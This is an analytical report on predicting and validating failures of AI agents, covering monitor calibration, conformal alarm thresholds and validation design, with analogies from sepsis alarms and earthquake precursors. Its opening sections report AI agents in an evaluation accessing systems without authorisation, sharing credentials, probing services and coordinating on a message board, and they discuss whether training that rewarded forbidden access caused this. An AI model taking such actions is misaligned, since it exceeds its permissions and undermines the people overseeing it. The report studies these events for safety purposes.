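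The agents' motive in the Hugging Face case is disputed. Hugging Face's analysts think the agents were trying to find the answers to their test. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct answer but believed the scorer also checked whether they had used the intended method. That counts against simple theft of answers and fits the view of Wijk and colleagues that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer. The agents could still have been looking for model solutions, since those would have shown the intended method.

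Investigators can't repeat the original incident, but they can rerun parts of it in a safe copy of the environment. Anthropic found that adding signs that an attack was unauthorised significantly reduced how often Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it. This is good evidence that missing information about permission contributed to that model's behaviour.

### Did earlier training shape the July behaviour?

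OpenAI has suggested that training during the period of unintended access shaped its agents' later behaviour. The order of events fits, because agents in training already had that access more than six weeks before the break-in. The mechanism is also plausible, because reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat whatever earned a high score. If forbidden access helped agents finish their training tasks, the training would have encouraged them to use it. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage other work. This supports the idea that learning to cheat on one task can lead to misbehaviour on others, but it isn't evidence that this happened to OpenAI's agents.

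The agents' new message board looks like a trace of this mechanism. OpenAI erased the old board when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July, and agents had a new one running on July 8. They can't have got the idea from messages on the old board. A habit acquired in training would explain the new board, but it may have a simpler explanation, that agents with the same problem and the same tools found the same solution twice.

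Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found agents probing public data services for weaknesses on three occasions between May 25 and June 21, after ordinary requests had failed. It linked two of these to OpenAI's agents and said the evidence is "consistent with, but does not prove" learning across training runs. It found the same pattern as early as March 6. The March behaviour can't have come from the known access in May, though later training may have made such behaviour more common.

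Other explanations don't involve special training. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93 percent of the discussion on the message board was about those 198. The agents had a goal they couldn't reach by permitted means, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. The agents also influenced each other. One hesitant agent went ahead after another posted that authorisation had arrived. OpenAI's training is evidently not necessary for this kind of behaviour, because models from a different developer have broken rules in similar ways. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute with open internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions in 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35.

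The suggestion is therefore plausible, but the public record doesn't separate it from its rivals. OpenAI could test it with a controlled comparison:

1. Take a version of the model saved before the first known access. Since agents wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20, it should be from before that date.
2. Train several copies on the same tasks for the same time, in a sealed environment with a simulated internet. Leave the forbidden route open for half of them and close it for the rest.
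3. Put every trained copy through the same sealed imitation of the July test, both alone and in groups. Agents that work alone can't be copying their neighbours.
4. Have reviewers who don't know which copy is which count the attempts to escape, set up a message board or use other people's credentials.

If the copies trained with the route open make more attempts, the access during training was a cause. If both groups make the same number, the July situation is the better explanation.

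Training several copies of a frontier model would be extremely expensive. A cheaper option is to run the imitation test on saved versions from April and July and compare the results. But the July version had also received more of every other kind of training, and it may attempt more just because it is more capable. A difference between the versions would therefore fit OpenAI's suggestion without confirming it, while finding no difference would count against it.

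The sample size would be the number of trained models, whichever test OpenAI chose. Running a thousand agents on one model would give a very precise measurement of that model's behaviour, but all the agents would share one training history.

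## Turning a warning into a probability

Responding to an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of failure exceeds C/L, the cost of a response divided by the loss it would prevent. This rule requires a monitor whose scores are accurate probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC doesn't show that they are accurate. If an engineer halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a stated risk of 80 percent would become 40 percent.

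For example, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested AI models on medical exam questions and case descriptions. One model, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave its answers probabilities that separated right from wrong fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.811. But those probabilities differed from its accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points, mainly because the model was overconfident. Another model, Laya, gave its answers an average probability of 72 percent and got 10 percent of them right.

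### Checking stated risks against outcomes

A monitor is calibrated if, among the runs to which it gives a risk of 20 percent, about 20 percent fail. The usual check is a *reliability table*, which groups runs by their stated risk and compares it with what happened. Say a monitor scores 20 runs, of which 4 fail:

| Stated risk | Runs | Failures | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 0% | 20 points |
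| 60% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 40 points |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |

The monitor ranks these runs well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but every stated risk is too high. The average gap between stated risk and actual failure rate, weighted by the share of runs at each score, is 27.5 percentage points, or 0.275. This average is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies to complete agent runs. Real monitors give many different scores, so an analyst has to group them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the ECE.

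Two other measures score each forecast separately, without bins, and lower scores are better on both. If p is the stated risk and Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the *Brier score* is the average of (p − Y)². The *log loss* is the average of −ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred).

| Stated risk | Squared errors | Log losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 × 0.2² = 0.40 | 10 × −ln 0.8 = 2.23 |
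| 60% | 1 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 1.60 | −ln 0.6 + 4 × −ln 0.4 = 4.18 |
| 90% | 3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² = 1.65 | 3 × −ln 0.9 + 2 × −ln 0.1 = 4.92 |
| Average over 20 runs | 3.65/20 = 0.183 | 11.33/20 = 0.566 |

Both measures are *proper*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, if the true probability is q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more severely. A forecast of 0 percent for a run that fails has a squared error of 1 but an infinite log loss.

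These scores mean little without a reference. The natural one is a forecast that always gives the base rate, here 20 percent. Its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and its log loss is 0.500. *Skill* is the improvement on that reference:

skill = 1 − (monitor's score / base-rate forecast's score)

A perfect monitor has a skill of 1, and one that does only as well as always predicting the base rate has a skill of 0. The monitor in the example has a skill of −0.14 by the Brier score and −0.13 by log loss. Despite its AUROC of 0.89, its probabilities were less accurate than a forecast of 20 percent for every run.

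This fault is easy to correct by replacing the three stated risks with the observed rates of 0, 20 and 60 percent. The ranking stays the same, but the Brier score falls to 0.10 and the skill rises to 0.375. That figure overstates the improvement, because the same 20 runs were used to fit and test the correction. An analyst should fit the correction on one set of runs and score it on another. The usual methods also fit a curve instead of copying the rates. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and *isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never go down.

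### Learning the base rate

A low ECE doesn't show that a monitor is useful, because the constant forecast of 20 percent has an ECE of zero in the example.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state after each action how likely it was to complete a household task in the text game ALFWorld. Four versions of the training rewarded the model for keeping the squared error between its stated confidence and the outcome small. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

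But only 5.7 percent of the steps belonged to attempts that succeeded. A constant forecast of 5.7 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or 0.054. The trained agents' skill was therefore between about 0 and 0.18, and Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from the agent learning the base rate. In the first three steps, where the success rate was 20.1 percent, the skill was between 0.02 and 0.15. Training also improved the ranking in those steps, raising the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mainly by helping the agent recognise which tasks it would fail rather than which attempts at the same task would fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same pattern with other monitors.

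Even a calibrated monitor with positive skill may leave out useful information. Baidya and colleagues grouped runs that a simple monitor had given similar failure probabilities. Within those groups, the failure rate still varied with a second score, based on evidence from individual turns. Combining this score with the monitor's probability gave better predictions than the monitor alone.

### When failures are rarer than in training

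Developers often train a monitor on equal numbers of failed and successful runs, because failures are too rare in normal use to learn from. The monitor's scores are then much too high to be used as probabilities of failure in normal use. If only 2 percent of runs fail in normal use, a run with a score of 0.80 has about a 7.5 percent probability of failure.

The correction uses odds, which are p/(1 − p):

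odds in use = stated odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

A score of 0.80 means odds of failure of 4 to 1. Because the training data had equal numbers of failures and successes, these odds mean that signs like these were four times as common among failures as among successes. In normal use, only 2 percent of cases are failures, or 1 for every 49 successes, so the corrected odds are 4 to 49. That is a probability of 4/53, or about 7.5 percent.

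| Score from training on half failures | Probability where 2% of runs fail |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% |
| 0.95 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 67% |

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation in reverse. It divides a classifier's odds by the base-rate odds to find how much more likely a sequence of scores is among failed runs than among successful ones.

Base rates can differ widely between settings. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested several models on customer service and software tool tasks, and success rates ranged from 5 to 68 percent depending on the model and tasks.

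The correction requires scores that were calibrated in the training setting. It also assumes that only the proportion of failures has changed, and that the signs look the same as before among failures and among successes. In the invented case of the coding agent, a burst of tool errors occurred in 47 percent of the runs that ended in a deletion and 17 percent of the harmless runs. If the company moved to an unreliable network, bursts might occur in 35 percent of the harmless runs. The probability of a deletion after a burst would then fall from 5 to 2.6 percent, even though deletions were as common as before. The formula can't correct for this, because it adjusts only for a change in the base rate. The company would have to collect outcomes on the new network and recalibrate the monitor.

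### The same run at step 5 and step 50

A monitor that updates its risk during a run makes many forecasts about one outcome, and each has to be right for the moment when it appears. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the target at step t as

q(t) = P(success | everything that has happened up to step t)

Someone could estimate the probability of failure at step t by restoring the run to that step and continuing it many times, as in counterfactual replay. This probability can rise or fall as the agent makes mistakes and repairs them.

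Runs still going at step 50 are a selected group. Say 100 runs reach step 5, and 20 of them will fail. By step 50, 70 have finished successfully and 30 are still going, including all 20 that will fail. A monitor with no other information should give a risk of 20 percent at step 5 and 67 percent at step 50. If it still gives 20 percent at step 50, it will greatly underestimate the risk.

Pooling the two steps can hide such errors. In the example, 40 of the 130 forecasts (100 at step 5 and 30 at step 50) are for runs that fail. A monitor that always gave a risk of 31 percent would look calibrated in the pooled table, although its forecast would be too high at step 5 and less than half the true risk at step 50.

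*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the ECE separately at checkpoints along a run. In its tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Such a baseline can do well because long runs tend to fail. In Hathidara's study, the 20.1 percent of attempts that succeeded contained only 5.7 percent of the steps, which implies that failed attempts were about four times as long on average.

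Lin and colleagues also warn that accurate confidence in each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole run. An agent might get each of 50 steps right 98 percent of the time, with any single mistake ruining the run. If mistakes were independent, 36 percent of runs (0.98⁵⁰) would succeed. The success rate would be 98 percent if the agent got every step wrong in 2 percent of runs and made no mistakes in the rest, and zero if every run had exactly one mistake.

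### A proper score for the whole run

Researchers often reduce a run's forecasts to one number, such as their average, and score that. This can reward dishonest forecasts. If the true risk is 50 percent at step 1 and 75 percent at step 2, an honest forecaster's average is 62.5 percent. A forecaster who reports 50 percent and then 100 percent has an average of 75 percent, which matches the true risk at step 2, and can expect a better score.

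Raghu and colleagues avoid this by scoring every forecast before combining them. Their *Trajectory Proper Score* is

TPS = w(1) × S(F(1), Y) + … + w(T) × S(F(T), Y)

F(t) is the forecast at step t, Y is the final outcome, S is any proper score signed so that higher is better, and the w's are positive weights fixed in advance. The default weights, 2(T − t + 1)/[T(T + 1)], give the earliest forecasts the most weight. For a three-step run (T = 3), they are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. If the forecasts put the risk of failure at 20, 40 and 90 percent and the run then fails, the weighted log score is (3/6) ln 0.2 + (2/6) ln 0.4 + (1/6) ln 0.9, or −1.13.

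They prove that only a forecaster who states the true probability at every step gets the best expected score. This follows because, at each step, stating the true probability given what has happened so far gives the best expected score, and a sum of these scores with positive weights is highest when each score is highest. The steps don't have to be independent.

To show the difference in practice, Raghu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B output confidence estimates throughout 201 customer service runs. Most were close to 90, 95 or 100 percent. Recalibrating them with Platt scaling lowered the AUROC by only 0.010 but raised the log version of the TPS by 5.67. That increase moved the forecasts from 5.66 below the score of a constant base-rate forecast to 0.008 above it.

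The 5.67 is large partly because the log score heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong, and another proper score would give a smaller number. The 0.008 is more informative. After the scale was corrected, the model's confidence was hardly more useful than knowing its average success rate.

Runs that stop before finishing cause a further problem, because their outcome is unknown. In 308 runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 hit the step limit before finishing. Scoring only the 163 finished runs gave a score of −0.816, while scoring all 308, with the unfinished runs counted as failures, gave −0.657. The forecasts were the same, so the difference came entirely from which runs were included. The unfinished runs averaged 30 steps, compared with 10 for the finished ones, so leaving them out probably removes many of the harder tasks.

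Their treatment of unfinished runs assumes that the cut-off doesn't depend on how the run is going. This holds for a fixed step limit but not for a monitor that stops runs it scores as risky. Stopping those runs removes the outcomes an analyst needs to check the monitor's high scores. A company could let a random share of flagged runs continue in a safe copy of the environment and use their outcomes to calibrate the monitor.

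### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal methods* don't try to make each probability right. They set a threshold on a score, good or bad, so that a chosen error rate stays below a limit. A false-alarm limit of 5 percent could work like this:

1. Collect 99 successful runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. For each run, record the highest risk score at any step.
3. Sort these 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
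4. Raise an alarm in a new run when its score first exceeds the threshold.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new run could equally well have been any of the 100. If the new run will succeed, its highest score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or above, which has a 5 percent chance of happening. The guarantee would hold even for a useless score, but the monitor would then catch few failures.

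The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the analyst might have collected, so an unlucky set could give a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 8 percent. Sadhuka and colleagues choose a stricter threshold, which keeps the rate below the limit with a stated confidence. Their method needs at least 59 successful runs to keep the rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. With fewer runs, it never raises an alarm.

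E-valuator was tested on six sets of mathematics and general questions with two tool-using agents and a reasoning model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the false-alarm limit was a generous 40 percent. The original scores, used directly, caught 84 percent of failures but raised alarms in 60 percent of successful runs. E-valuator caught 78 percent of failures and raised alarms in 31 percent of successful runs.

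Recalibrating the original scores didn't keep false alarms within the limit. Suppose 90 runs have a calibrated 30 percent chance of success and 10 have a 90 percent chance. Stopping every run with a chance below 40 percent would stop 27 of the 36 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 75 percent. Calibrated scores show what share of flagged runs would succeed, but that doesn't limit the share of successful runs that get flagged.

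*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that many conformal guarantees apply to one prediction at a time. An agent's run contains many predictions. Taking each run's highest score solves this, because the guarantee then applies to the run as a whole. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for complete runs. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

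Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, check a run after each of its first six rounds and divide the permitted errors among the checks. They tested this method in two text-based environments with three small models, and set targets for the share of successful runs that had to survive the checks. The actual share was within one standard deviation of the target in all 24 tests. With a 90 percent target, the method saved up to 60 percent of the tokens. A standard conformal threshold saved more but could miss the target when few runs were available to set it.

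The guarantee no longer holds when new runs differ from those used to set the threshold, for example because the company has changed the model, users bring different tasks, or an attacker is trying to avoid the alarm. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several methods on medical and mathematics questions arranged in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders. A fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 14 of them, and standard conformal risk control did so in 4. The paper's own method never exceeded the limit, but in 9 of the 16 orders it never acted. These orders are a worst case, so the counts don't show how often the guarantee would fail in ordinary use.

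A limit on the false alarm rate still holds if only the base rate of failure changes, because the limit applies only to successful runs. But it doesn't give the probability that a flagged run will fail.

### Failures that haven't happened yet

As with false alarms, a failure that has never occurred in n runs may still have a rate of up to about 3/n. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves this chance at 5 percent or more is

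p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, which gives it its name, the *rule of three*.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1 percent, and a company that made 1,000 runs a month at that rate would have about ten failures a month. With a single failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 runs. By the same arithmetic, Ruan and colleagues need 299 successful runs, even if their checks stop none of them, to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of successful runs survive the checks.

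The runs have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks give less information than 300 attempts at different tasks. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the sample, and whether a result carries over to a new system has to be tested separately.

### When to give a range, or no number

A single probability is misleading when the data are consistent with very different ones. In the reliability table, 3 of the 5 runs with a stated risk of 90 percent failed, which is an observed rate of 60 percent with a 95 percent interval from 15 to 95 percent. With no failures in 300 runs, the best single estimate depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions. Two standard starting assumptions give 0.33 and 0.17 percent, so "below about 1 percent" is a better summary than either.

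Uncertainty about the base rate matters just as much. If the true base rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4 percent, a score of 0.80 from the monitor trained on data that was half failures means a risk of between 2 and 14 percent. That range is precise enough if a response is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1 percent. If a response is worthwhile only above 5 percent, the company needs a better estimate of the base rate before it can use the monitor.

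Sometimes an analyst should give no probability. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* treats four errors in each language as too few to judge whether a model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. A warning sign found by reading one failed run rests on even less evidence until someone counts how often it appears in other runs.

The network-scanning alert of June 27 is a similar case. OpenAI hasn't published how many such alerts its staff received or how many preceded a break-in, so outsiders don't have the data to calculate a probability. Security engineers who reviewed the alert without knowing the outcome could still estimate one. An investigator could report their lowest and highest estimates, but should label them as judgements because no observed frequency supports them.

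## Validating the pattern on cases that did not suggest it

After the break-in at Hugging Face, an investigator might propose that staff stop any test in which agents scan the internal network. The rule fits the June 27 alert only because the investigator derived it from that alert. To find out whether it works in general, the investigator needs to test it on cases they did not use to form it.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

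Suppose an analyst reads the logs of a few deletions by the coding agent and proposes an alarm for bursts of tool errors. The easiest test is to run the agent again on the same tasks. If the bursts preceded the original deletions by coincidence, they won't keep appearing before new ones. But a badly documented database in one task may lead to both the errors and the deletions. New runs of that task will repeat the pattern, so the alarm can pass this test and still be useless on other tasks.

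New tasks expose this mistake if no task appears in both the old and new data. Tasks from the same source can resemble each other. De Negri and colleagues, for example, got few early warnings on Llama when the prompts came from new sources. Even on new tasks, a monitor can score well by detecting which tasks are difficult, so the analyst also has to compare runs of the same task.

The analyst might develop the alarm on runs up to the end of June and test it on runs from July onwards. A random split would be a weaker test, because runs from the same week, which share a model version and any network faults, would land on both sides. Later runs still come from the same company, so if its logging software counts every retry as a separate error, the alarm may depend on that way of counting without anyone noticing.

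Other systems and organisations have different habits and different base rates of failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates from 41 to 86.7 percent across seven agent frameworks, so an alarm's precision would vary between them even if its recall and false-alarm rate didn't. Anyone who claims to have found a general warning sign needs it to work on other systems too, though a company that only wants to protect its own database doesn't.

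An analyst with finished records from ten companies can still try several thresholds and report the one that works. *Prospective validation* prevents this because the analyst fixes the rule and software logs every alarm before anyone knows the outcome. It also shows whether the data arrive in time, which may not be clear from finished logs because a late entry looks as if it had been there all along.

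| Test | Error it exposes | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same tasks | A coincidence in the runs the analyst read | A pattern peculiar to those tasks |
| New tasks | A pattern peculiar to the old tasks | An alarm that only recognises hard tasks |
| Later period | Dependence on one model version or one way of using the agent | Dependence on the company's own software and staff |
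| Other systems and organisations | Dependence on one company's set-up | A threshold or definition chosen after seeing the outcomes |
| Frozen rule, alarms logged before the outcomes | Choices made with hindsight, and data that arrive too late | Effects of responding to the alarm, and conditions that didn't occur during the test |

A prospective test at one company doesn't replace tests at others. The best evidence comes from several organisations testing the same rule at the same time, with the rule fixed in advance.

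### What to fix before the test

For the coding agent, the analyst could write down this plan:

| Choice | Example | What could happen if the analyst left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Share of tool calls in the past 5 minutes that returned an error | Counting timeouts as errors only when that helps |
| Threshold | 15 percent, with at least ten calls | Picking the value that best fits the outcomes |
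| Onset rule | The moment the first command that deletes a production table executes | Moving the onset later, which turns late alarms into early ones |
| Warning window | 2 to 22 minutes before the onset | Widening the window until it includes an alarm |
| Comparison forecast | The deletion rate for the same task and configuration file over the past three months | Choosing a forecast that is easy to beat |
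| Stopping date | March 31, whatever the results | Stopping at a lucky moment |

People often forget to set the stopping date in advance. Suppose an analyst collects data in ten equal batches, runs a significance test at the 5 percent level on all the data so far after each batch, and stops as soon as the result is significant. A sign with no predictive value then has about a 19 percent chance of passing, rather than 5 percent.

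A fixed threshold may behave differently on new data, so De Negri and colleagues report the false-alarm rate again on the test answers. If a monitor outputs probabilities, the plan should also include a reliability table for the new cases.

The analyst should give a dated copy of the plan to someone who can't alter it. If a software fault forces a change to the rule during the test, the analyst counts the earlier alarms towards the old rule and starts a new test for the changed one.

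### How little five failures prove

Serious failures are rare, so an investigator may have only a handful. Say a company freezes a warning rule, five failures follow, and the rule raises an alarm before all of them. The observed recall is 100 percent. But if the true recall is R and the failures are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is Rⁿ. The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the recall at which this chance falls to 2.5 percent:

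R = 0.025^(1/n)

(The rule of three used 5 percent because it gave only an upper limit. This interval could have missed on either side, so each side gets half.)

| Failures with an alarm | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5–100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83–100% |

A rule that catches five out of five failures could therefore still miss half of all failures. If it catches four out of five, the interval runs from 28 to 99 percent. The network-scanning alert preceded the only break-in examined, so its recall could be almost anything, even if someone had fixed the rule in advance.

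The interval is wider if the failures share a developer or a cause. If a single faulty software library led to all five, the company has really seen one case five times. A common approximation for n failures from the same developer is

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between failures in whether the sign appears. If ρ is 0.5, five failures are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, and the lower limit drops from 48 to about 11 percent.

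None of this applies if the investigator chose the sign because it preceded the five failures. If 40 independent candidate signs each appear before half of all failures by coincidence, the chance that at least one precedes all five is 72 percent.

### Independent data and independent evaluators

"Independent validation" can mean validation on independent data or by an independent evaluator. Data are independent if the new cases don't share whatever might have produced the pattern in the old ones. An evaluator is independent if they didn't propose the rule, don't gain from its success and can choose which cases to examine.

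A developer that tests its own monitor on another company's logs has independent data but no independent evaluator, so it might drop the cases that went badly without reporting them. An outside auditor who reanalyzes the developer's original logs can find programming errors and convenient choices, but a coincidental pattern in those logs will still appear. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in were outsiders, but OpenAI had set the period they covered, which limited both their data and their independence as evaluators.

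### Sepsis alarms in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alarm, scored lower when outside evaluators tested it on new data. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, the hospital software company Epic, which makes the model, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a 95 percent interval from 0.61 to 0.70.

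The results behind the pooled figure vary widely. The review reports a heterogeneity index of 99.7 percent, meaning almost none of the variation looks like sampling error. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external validations. A hospital couldn't have learned how well the alarm would work on its own wards from either Epic's figures or the average. The outside studies also used three different alarm thresholds, so their recall and precision aren't directly comparable.

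In 2024, Kamran and colleagues evaluated a sepsis model with an earlier cut-off, counting only predictions made before clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment, and its AUROC dropped to 0.47. Testing at more hospitals would not have exposed this problem, because clinicians everywhere order tests for patients they suspect of having sepsis, and a model that picks up their suspicion can pass external validation anywhere.

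Both sets of results concern the first version of the model, which Epic has since replaced. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, far better than the pooled figure for the old version. Precision remained low, staff received many alerts, and performance varied considerably between institutions. The study still recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

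Later work on the timing problem is more encouraging, though the result depends on the cut-off time for predictions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* excluded predictions made after clinicians ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC fell slightly under one official definition of sepsis and did not fall under two others. When the cut-off was the first order for a lactate test, which can come earlier, the AUROC fell to 0.75 under one of those two definitions. An evaluator who had not chosen the definition and cut-off beforehand could have reported whichever result they preferred.

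### The two-hour earthquake signal

A dispute about earthquakes shows how much outsiders can find by re-examining old data. In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, Bletery and Nocquet (2024) defend the claim they published a year earlier that faults start to slip slowly about two hours before a large earthquake.

They had collected GPS readings from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, 3,026 series in all. The movement would be too small to see before any one earthquake, so they added up the evidence from all of them:

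S(t) = sum over earthquakes i and stations j of [u_ij(t) · g_ij] / σ_ij²

Here u is a station's measured movement, and g is the movement that slip at the coming earthquake's starting point would cause. Their product is positive if the station moves in the expected direction. Dividing by σ², the square of the station's noise level, gives less weight to noisy stations. The sum rose in the last two hours, and its final smoothed value was 1.82 times the highest value in the preceding 46 hours. It also rose for 23 steps in a row. Both measures were at least this high in only 0.03 percent of 100,000 random periods at the same stations.

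In July 2023, Bradley and Hubbard (2023) published a reanalysis on their website, using Bletery and Nocquet's public data and code. GPS stations in one region share noise, such as errors from the atmosphere or the calculated satellite orbits. Owen (2023), in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, reports that the signal disappeared when Bradley and Hubbard removed this shared noise. They also produced a similar signal from the noise of distant stations alone. Their analysis was not peer reviewed, but Bletery and Nocquet repeated both steps on the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations and got the same results.

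Bletery and Nocquet reply that the filter may also remove real slip. They added artificial slip to real GPS noise, applied the filter, and found that it had removed the slip as if it were noise. The objection is fair, but the result depended heavily on which period of noise they used, and they say the filter generally made the artificial slip easier to see. Their experiment shows that the filter could have erased a real signal, but it doesn't establish that this happened.

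The figure of 0.03 percent is also less decisive than it looks. In another test, Bletery and Nocquet kept the real readings from before each earthquake but shuffled the expected movements among the stations. If the signal came from slip on the fault, shuffling should have destroyed it. The median ratio was still 1.23, and 6.5 percent of the shuffles did at least as well as the correct arrangement. Shuffling tests more directly than the earlier comparison whether the stations moved as slip would move them. The signal also weakens strongly without the three earthquakes that carry about 40 percent of the weight.

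Adding 19 later earthquakes raised the ratio from 1.82 to 2.1, but the run of consecutive increases became much shorter because the sum dipped in the final minutes. Bletery and Nocquet now consider the length of that run a poor measure. They may be right, but they reached this view after seeing the update. If they had fixed both measures in 2023, only the ratio would have held up. The updated sum also includes the original 90 earthquakes, so it doesn't test the pattern on new cases alone.

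Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the method to the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023. At first they found a signal with a ratio of 3.67, far above that of any of 192 randomly timed "fake earthquakes". The signal was strongest at the earthquake's true starting point, and it remained after they removed shared noise. But the software had processed each day separately, which left jumps at midnight in the records of two of the most influential stations, and the earthquake struck soon after, at 01:17 UTC. When Wang and colleagues processed the days continuously, the signal disappeared. The fake earthquakes were a poor control for this error because most of them didn't fall just after midnight.

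The origin of the global signal remains unsettled. Bradley and Hubbard independently evaluated the old data, but the 2024 update added new data without a new evaluator. Almost all the evidence depends on one laboratory's processing of the GPS records. Data from a different type of instrument would be more informative. Bletery and Nocquet cite a study of ground tilt that found no evidence of slow slip before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, though it could have missed slip below an equivalent magnitude of 6.4.

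Even if the signal were real, it could not yet be used as a warning. Roland Bürgmann, a geophysicist at Berkeley, told Owen that the study would have been impossible without knowing when, where and how big the earthquakes were. The formula requires the starting point and direction of slip, which nobody knows two hours before an earthquake.

### When people act on the warning

People may prevent an AI agent's failure by stopping the agent after an alarm, which they can't do with an earthquake. Once they start doing so, the log no longer shows how well the alarm predicts failures, because a failure they prevented looks like a false alarm.

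The damage gets worse if the company retrains its monitor on that log. Suppose 10 percent of runs with a certain sign would end in a deletion without intervention, and staff prevent four out of five of these deletions. The log will record deletions in 2 percent of such runs, close to the base rate of 1.9 percent. A monitor trained on the log will treat the sign as harmless and stop raising the alarm, so staff will no longer intervene and the rate will return to 10 percent.

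Acting on a monitor's warning can also cause the failure that the monitor predicted. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the run will fail. Most developers would be pleased with its AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks, although the 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks and the score doesn't separate hard tasks from bad runs.

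They then let the critic intervene when it put the risk of failure above 60 percent. In one version, software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the agent received a warning message. Each version ran with and without a correction to the critic's probabilities, which makes four set-ups. On the question set HotPotQA, none of them improved the success rate of any agent:

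| Agent's model | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, across four set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–39% |

To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues compare runs of the same tasks with and without the critic. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without it, r the share of those failures that succeed with it (recoveries), and d the share of successes that fail with it (disruptions). Then

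change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening helps only if p > d/(r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those runs that intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it makes fail. When most runs would have succeeded anyway, even a modest d can outweigh the recoveries. On HotPotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps. Typically the agent already had the right answer, and undoing its action made it abandon that answer and start searching.

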